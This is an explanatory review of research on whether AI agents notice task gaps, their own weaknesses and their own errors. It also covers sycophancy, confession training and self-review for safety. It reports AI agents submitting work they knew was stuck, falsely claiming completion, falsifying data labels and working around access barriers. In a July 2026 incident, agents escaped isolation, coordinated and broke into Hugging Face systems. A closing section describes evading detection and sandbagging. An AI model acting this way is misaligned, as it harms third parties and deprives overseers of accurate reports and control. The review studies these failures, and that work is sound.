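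Most gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude had the database request but could not inspect the database or run queries, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A harness that collects all the agent's questions before work starts would therefore miss most of the questions the agent needs to ask.

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures by cause and found that the models failed in different ways. GPT models mostly acted on mistaken beliefs and seldom noticed a gap, so having the tool barely changed their behaviour. Claude noticed gaps more often. In 45% of the failures where it departed from what the user wanted, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. The GPT pattern is a failure of monitoring and the Claude pattern is a failure of control, so they probably need different remedies.

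Training can improve both the asking and the results. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. A question with probability $p$ of being relevant earns

$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p)$$

on average, which is positive when $p$ is above 25%. The final reward lowers that threshold further. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and the reverse.

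However, every task in this training had gaps, and an agent that found none received no final reward. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model would ask unnecessary questions when a user's request was already complete. Testing that would require including some complete tasks, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Knowing one's weak subjects

HiL-Bench and the blocked tasks concern gaps in the task. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, looked at whether models act on gaps in their own ability. The benchmark's eight experiments cover 16 models, mostly open ones, at four levels:

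1. **Single subjects.** Models answer 5,000 questions in eight subjects, such as arithmetic, logic and spatial reasoning. They also bet on their answers, decline questions, choose between easy and hard ones, and call on tools.
2. **Transfer.** Wang compares a model's accuracy in a subject with its confidence on tasks that need the same skill without naming it. The correlations ran from 0.02 to 0.18, with signs ignored, so the two were hardly related.
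3. **Combination.** Models predict their success on tasks that need two subjects at once. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, while none got more than 54% right.
4. **Self-regulation.** Models have to use what they know about themselves when they decide whether to answer, use a tool or pass the question on.

The main experiment at the fourth level uses two-part tasks, with each part from a different subject. Wang counts a subject as weak if the model's accuracy on it was below the model's own median. The *confident failure rate* is the share of parts from weak subjects that the model answered on its own and got wrong.

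| What the model had | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its past results | 60.0% |
| Its own scores in each subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| No choice, because the harness sent weak subjects elsewhere | 14.3% |

Showing models their own scores made no difference, but telling them to use the scores helped somewhat. This supports Wang's view that the models lacked control more than information.

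The last row is weaker evidence than it appears. The measure counts only parts from weak subjects, and those are the parts the harness took away from the model, so the rate was bound to fall. The harness also made the decision for the model, so the decision would earn no credit under the authorship check of Chen and colleagues. The model would not have failed 38.7% of the parts that the harness sent elsewhere.

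The whole system's success rate is a better guide to whether this routing is worthwhile. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when whatever handled the redirected parts was right about half the time, which is a real gain but much smaller than the 76% reduction in confident failures that Wang emphasises.

Wang also combines self-knowledge and behaviour in a "knowing-doing index", which was negative for 13 of the 16 models. He interprets negative values as a sign that a model knows better than it acts. The index is

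$$\text{gap} - (1 - \text{confident failure rate}),$$

where the gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and when it simply answers. That difference does not measure self-knowledge. The index also gets lower as a model's behaviour improves. A model that never failed confidently would have an index of the gap minus 1, the worst value possible for that gap, while DeepSeek-V3, which failed confidently on every weak part, had the highest index of all. Wang treats the index as secondary, and the results in the table do not depend on it.

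Missing data and sampling settings also affect the results in the table. Failed calls to the models left 28% of the data missing in this experiment. If all missing answers count as wrong, the routing reduces confident failures by 56% instead of 73%. When Wang retested five models on 100 tasks with more random sampling, the starting rate averaged 38%, compared with 71% in the main experiment. That difference is larger than the effect of the instruction.

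### Good and bad changes of mind

An agent that reaches the right judgement can still lose it when someone questions it. To measure this, Chen and colleagues let the agent finish and then gave it one neutral request to reconsider. Their measure, *challenge response asymmetry*, subtracts harmful changes of mind from helpful ones:

$$\text{CRA} = P(\text{right after} \mid \text{wrong before}) - P(\text{wrong after} \mid \text{right before})$$

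An agent scores 0 if it never changes its judgements or if it always reverses them. The maximum score is 1, which an agent gets by correcting all its wrong judgements and keeping all its right ones.

On the retail tasks used for tuning, with the harness tuned for both goals, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgements about feasibility when challenged and changed 2.5% of its right ones to wrong ones, a CRA of 55.4 points. By the keep-and-fix formula, a challenge with these rates improves accuracy if the agent was initially right less than about 96% of the time. The agent could keep working after the challenge, so some of the corrections may reflect new evidence.

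The Terminal-Bench results were less encouraging. After the challenge, 13.1% of the runs in which the agent had abandoned a blocked task did not meet the full standard, and no run in which it had not abandoned the task improved enough to meet it. The 13.1% figure overstates the harm, since some of those abandonments may already have been for the wrong reason. The challenge also led the agent to abandon feasible tasks in 2 of 86 runs, compared with 12 of 86 for GPT-4o, which had a harness tuned separately for it.

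### Recording the evidence before the complaint

An agent may spoil correct work after a user mistakenly criticizes it, which Bui (2026) calls a *false reversal*. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent whose code passes all 153 tests. The user replies that the code is wrong and should be redone, so the agent rewrites it, and the new version fails three of the tests.

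His remedy is for the agent to write a private checklist before it reads the user's reply. Each entry has a claim about the work, the evidence for it and a confidence between 0 and 1. The agent then follows a rule:

| Confidence in the claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault, and change the work only if the check confirms it |
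| Below 50% | Ask a question before editing if several claims could be at fault | Fix that part and keep the rest |

Bui tested the method on five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. In one experiment, each model received 15 sound reports or calculations paired with mistaken criticism and five flawed ones paired with valid criticism. The table sums the results for all five models. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of sound drafts kept and the share of flawed drafts fixed, so it uses the same two kinds of change as CRA.

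| Method | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 0.71 |
| Checklist written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 0.75 |
| Checklist before the complaint, no confidence values | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 0.75 |
| Full checklist before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 0.90 |

The same checklist helped much less when the model wrote it after reading the complaint. Bui concludes that by then the model adjusts its record to agree with the user. An early checklist without confidence values did little better, so timing was not enough by itself. However, that version also used a different rule, under which the agent changes any claim the user contradicts, so the missing confidence values may not be the only reason.

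The most dramatic result comes from a test in which models reviewed finished code, judging whether a patch met its requirements before and after a complaint that named no fault. Without the checklist, the complaint lowered the models' confidence by about as much on requirements the code met as on those it did not. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct "requirement met" judgements without the checklist and 1 in 6,130 with it. But the checklist includes a rule that a model should keep any claim it rated at 50% or more when the complaint is vague, so this result mainly shows that the models followed the rule. The rule would equally protect a mistaken claim that the model was confident in.

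A fairer test gave models an equal mix of valid and mistaken hints about exam questions. The checklist raised balanced accuracy by 6 to 7 points in the four Flash models. Only the strongest prompts telling a model to stand firm matched the checklist in resisting mistaken hints, and they also made the model reject more of the valid ones.

The benefit was less consistent for the strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon. It spoiled none of the sound reports without the checklist and one of 15 with it. In another set of exam questions, its final accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.8%. In longer coding sessions, however, it made unnecessary edits after 23% of mistaken complaints, down from 58%. The users in these sessions were simulated, and their mistaken complaints were usually short and vague, the kind the rule handles best.

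Writing the checklist before the work is finished can make the agent defend a draft it should still be changing. Bui therefore also tried having the agent write the checklist only if its overall confidence was below 90%. With this change, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 74% of real bugs, up from 52%, in sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints.

The checklist is also useful only to the extent that the agent's confidence in it is justified. On financial questions, the smaller models often calculated wrongly at first, and keeping that answer after a helpful hint lowered their accuracy. In some coding sessions, a user's mistaken complaint ended up in a later checklist, and the agent treated it as a verified fact.

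## Whether self-reflection makes agents safer

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent is about to delete backups that the company still needs. Relying on the agent's own check to prevent this assumes four things:

1. The agent can tell that the deletion is wrong.
2. It says so to someone.
3. It changes course.
4. Its check does not fail for the same reason as its work. An agent that thinks backups older than 30 days are disposable will plan the deletion because of that belief, then approve it because of the same belief.

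Saying so and changing course can partly replace each other, because a person who hears of the deletion in time can stop it. Let $t$ be the chance that the agent recognises a harmful action it is about to take, $c$ the chance that it then changes course, and $s$ the chance that, if it doesn't, it warns someone who stops it. The share of harmful actions prevented is

$$t\,[c+(1-c)\,s].$$

If all three are 80%, the check prevents 77% of the harm. If $t$ is 30%, it prevents at most 30%, however honest and obedient the agent is. The fourth premise affects how $t$ should be measured, because an agent might recognise 90% of the harmful actions that a researcher shows it and far fewer of the ones it would take itself. Earlier results give some reason for concern, since agents overestimate their success and seldom notice the defects in their own code.

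### Reviewing an answer for harm

*Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of self-review on text. Three small models translated French sentences into English and were supposed to refuse any that contained offensive language. The researchers then had the models review the translations of 445 offensive sentences that all three had translated anyway, along with 482 harmless ones.

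GPT-4o-mini blocked 75.8% of the offensive translations and 2.2% of the harmless ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked 36.3% of the offensive ones and almost none of the harmless ones. Llama 3.2 3B blocked harmless translations without catching many more offensive ones. Its success rates at blocking offensive translations and approving harmless ones averaged 56.9%, compared with 50% for a model that approved everything.

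GPT's result comes from the best of seven review prompts. Its average ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% depending on the wording. A prompt that suited one model could be the worst for another, so a developer would have to retest the prompt with every new model.

To test whether a reminder about offensive language would work as well as a review, the researchers also had the models judge the French request without the translation. GPT blocked the same share of offensive sentences as when it saw its own translation, but it wrongly blocked more harmless ones (17.1%). Gemini did better when it judged only the request.

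When harmful requests are rare, a 2.2% false-positive rate can mean that most blocked translations are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is offensive, GPT would block about 76 offensive translations and 2,200 harmless ones among 100,000 requests, or about 29 harmless ones for each offensive one.

Liu and colleagues think the review worked because translating had distracted the models from the rule about offensive content, and the review let them check the rule with no other task to do. A review should be much less useful when a model's first answer follows from its beliefs.

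### When the review repeats the mistake

Their test of gender bias shows what that looks like. The models described people in various professions, and the researchers counted a description as biased if it used "he" or "she" for no reason. On review, GPT flagged 77.0% of the biased descriptions and passed 94.3% of the others. Some of those it missed used "he", which it treated as the normal pronoun for the profession. Gemini flagged only 44.2%, and defended calling a flight attendant "she" on the grounds that language mirrors reality. The association that had produced the pronoun also excused it. (Some people would side with Gemini about individual sentences, so part of the miss rate may be disagreement with a strict definition.)

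A stronger reviewer helped the two weaker models. When GPT reviewed the translations by Gemini and Llama, it caught 79.5% of the offensive ones and passed 82.1% of the harmless ones, which was better overall than those models did when they reviewed their own. GPT did even better on its own translations, so reviewing its own work did not put it at a disadvantage. This fits the earlier finding that a model's blind spot for its own errors shrinks when it is explicitly asked for a review. But a second model may make the same misjudgments as the first, as the three coding models did when they mostly agreed on which tasks they would solve and were mostly wrong.

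### Checking an action before taking it

An offensive translation can be withheld, but an agent may be unable to undo a purchase or deletion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safety test of agents working in email, messaging, sales and project-management software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. In one condition, the agent also had a confirmation policy listing when it must pause for the user's approval, such as before some purchases and messages. The agent has to check its plans against the policy, and the user makes the final decision.

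The table shows how often things went wrong for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosed improperly | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
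| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's bad outcomes but did little for Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to be careful with consequential actions. For Sol, it prevented four fifths of the unauthorised transactions but just over a third of the improper disclosures. A likely reason is that an agent knows when it is making a purchase, but it has to notice that a file contains something private to avoid disclosing it. These figures cover only bad outcomes, so they don't show how often the policy made an agent ask for approval it didn't need. Such requests are false alarms, like wrongly blocked translations, and users who get too many may start approving them without reading.

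### Rewarding an honest report

An agent may not report a shortcut it knows it took, because admitting it can lower its reward in training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty. After the model has answered, a system message requests a *confession*, in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

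Suppose a model gets one point for fooling the grader and another for an honest confession. A model that cheats and confesses gets two points, and one that cheats and hides it gets one. If developers took back the first point after a confession, the model would get one point either way and have no reason to confess. However, a model that cheats and confesses still scores higher than one that tries honestly, fails and reports the failure accurately, which gets only one point. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers comparing this way of rewarding confessions to an anonymous tip line where culprits can report themselves and keep what they gained.

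In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to guarantee. It then put a word count after each sentence, as if it had checked, and labelled the 11-word opening sentence as having 12 words. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all test cases, so the share of violations that went unreported is higher. If the model broke its instructions in a fraction $v$ of cases, that share is

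$$\frac{0.044}{v},$$

which is 9% if it broke them half the time and 22% if it did so in one case in five.

A model might learn to cheat a reward for honesty. To test this, the researchers graded both the answers and the confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is easier to write than a consistent false one. This may change as models get better at writing false accounts, and OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

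Nearly all the unreported violations involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. Confession training therefore strengthens the premise that the agent reports what it knows, but not the premise that it can recognize its violations. The agent that misunderstood which backups were disposable would honestly report that it had followed every instruction. A confession also comes after the answer, when the backups have already been deleted. It could still prevent later harm if a person reads it and changes the instructions or the training.

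### False claims of completion

Without such training, agents sometimes report work or checks they never did. OpenAI measures this as *coding deception*, the rate at which a model's final response to a coding task misrepresents what happened. For example, a model may falsely claim that it completed an action, verified a result, had access to a tool, or still has work running in the background. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, Sol did this four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, where the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its usual instructions against deception, so the rates in normal use should be lower.

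A simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI's staff gives rates closer to normal use. Each model produced a new final turn for every task, with another language model simulating the tools, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave a rating of 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, for minor misbehaviour such as overstating confidence or claiming too much success. More serious cases, such as deleting cloud data without approval, were rare, with 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. The ratings cover eleven kinds of misbehaviour, so false claims account for only part of these rates.

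Anthropic's documents describe similar faults. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic drew on 886 real sessions of internal use and found six recurring patterns of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A strong model can thus fail to check its work even when it is easily able to. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review by thezvi of a slightly earlier model, reports that honesty improved, especially in agent work. It also says that the model became somewhat worse at resisting prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), and suggests that Anthropic had dropped some of the training against them because that training encouraged dishonesty. If so, Anthropic gave up some protection against these attacks to make the model more honest.

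Asking an agent whether its report is true will not always expose a false one, and a false report is more worrying when the agent stands by it under questioning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. When the prompt explained the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

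Apollo does not regard Astra's low rate as substantial evidence that the model is well aligned, partly because the testing period was short. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort, so the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the improved behaviour may be a warning sign.

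### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on very difficult cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were looking for solutions to their tasks.

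One agent noted in its reasoning that Hugging Face was an unrelated third party and that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but it then returned to its goal and the activity continued. The third premise is that an agent which recognises a problem will change course, and this agent did not. It is a serious example of the failure Chen and colleagues measured on blocked tasks, where the agent often identified the obstacle but did not respond properly.

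Another agent did pause after concluding that it should not harm real systems. A different agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent's judgement had been right, but it took the message as authorisation and continued, even though its peer had no authority to give permission. Other agents read the same board, described the activity as unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI's examples show that agents sometimes, but not always, hold back when they recognise that an action is wrong. They don't show how often this happens.

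The incident also bears on whether an agent reports its doubts. The agents' doubts appeared in their private reasoning, but OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of reasoning to these tests, so nobody who could have stopped the activity saw them at the time.

OpenAI traces much of the agents' persistence to tasks that may have had no solution. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that gets no credit for reporting that a task is impossible has an incentive to keep trying, much as a model has an incentive to guess when "I don't know" scores zero. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

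### Does recognising a limit lead to restraint?

In one test since the incident, OpenAI placed agents in ordinary office tasks just after they had met a barrier, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra's lower rate is not a result of practising on it. Most of the barriers concerned low-stakes matters.

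The UK government's AI Security Institute used a simulation closer to the July incident. Astra had a difficult cybersecurity task, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of the task in its reasoning every time, yet often went past them. It frequently asked the user for permission, and sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated messages.

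The difference between 12% and 0.4% suggests that the agent's main weakness was how it resolved doubt. It recognised that its permission was unclear and often acted as if it had permission. Users may therefore prevent more unauthorised actions by writing down what is forbidden than by asking the agent to reflect on whether an action is allowed, at least when they can foresee the action.

Astra also often suspected, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, these results overstate the danger. But it would have to be right every time, and in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

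### The risk from accurate self-knowledge

The four premises assume that the agent works for someone who wants to avoid harm. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict its own failures is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. In a cyberattack, a failed action can alert the defenders, so an agent that can predict when it would fail can avoid alerting them.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attacker's agent has ten possible actions. Five have a 95% chance of success and five have a 50% chance, and any failure leads to detection. An agent that can't tell them apart and tries all ten has a chance of remaining undetected of

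$$0.95^5\times0.5^5 \approx 2\%.$$

An agent that can tell safer actions from riskier ones, and takes only the five safer ones, has a 77% chance of going undetected. It achieves less but is much harder to catch. The advantage comes from the agent's discrimination, which also lets an honest user decide which of its work to review.

Accurate self-knowledge could also help a model to *sandbag*, which means deliberately scoring below its real ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions, believes it can solve 90 (including those 60), and wants to score 50. It tries to answer 50 of those 90 correctly and deliberately gets the other 50 questions on the test wrong. On average it scores only 33, because it can solve only two-thirds of the 90. A model that knew exactly which 60 it could solve would score 50. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would undershoot by enough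 for testers to notice.

On this view, overconfidence makes agents unreliable for ordinary users but also limits some of the ways they could do harm, and better calibration would remove that limit. The researchers warn that calibration could improve quickly. They do not conclude that developers should keep agents poorly calibrated, and doing so would be a questionable way to make them safe, since overconfident agents also cause accidents in ordinary work.

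The risk of misuse varies with the kind of self-evaluation. Predicting failure before acting helps an attacker directly. Confession training teaches a model to report what it has already done, which gives an attacker little. Stopping when permission is unclear hinders an attacker, who needs an agent that carries on. The agent's ability to tell when its action will go wrong, the first of the abilities in the four premises, therefore most needs watching for misuse, and all the others depend on it.
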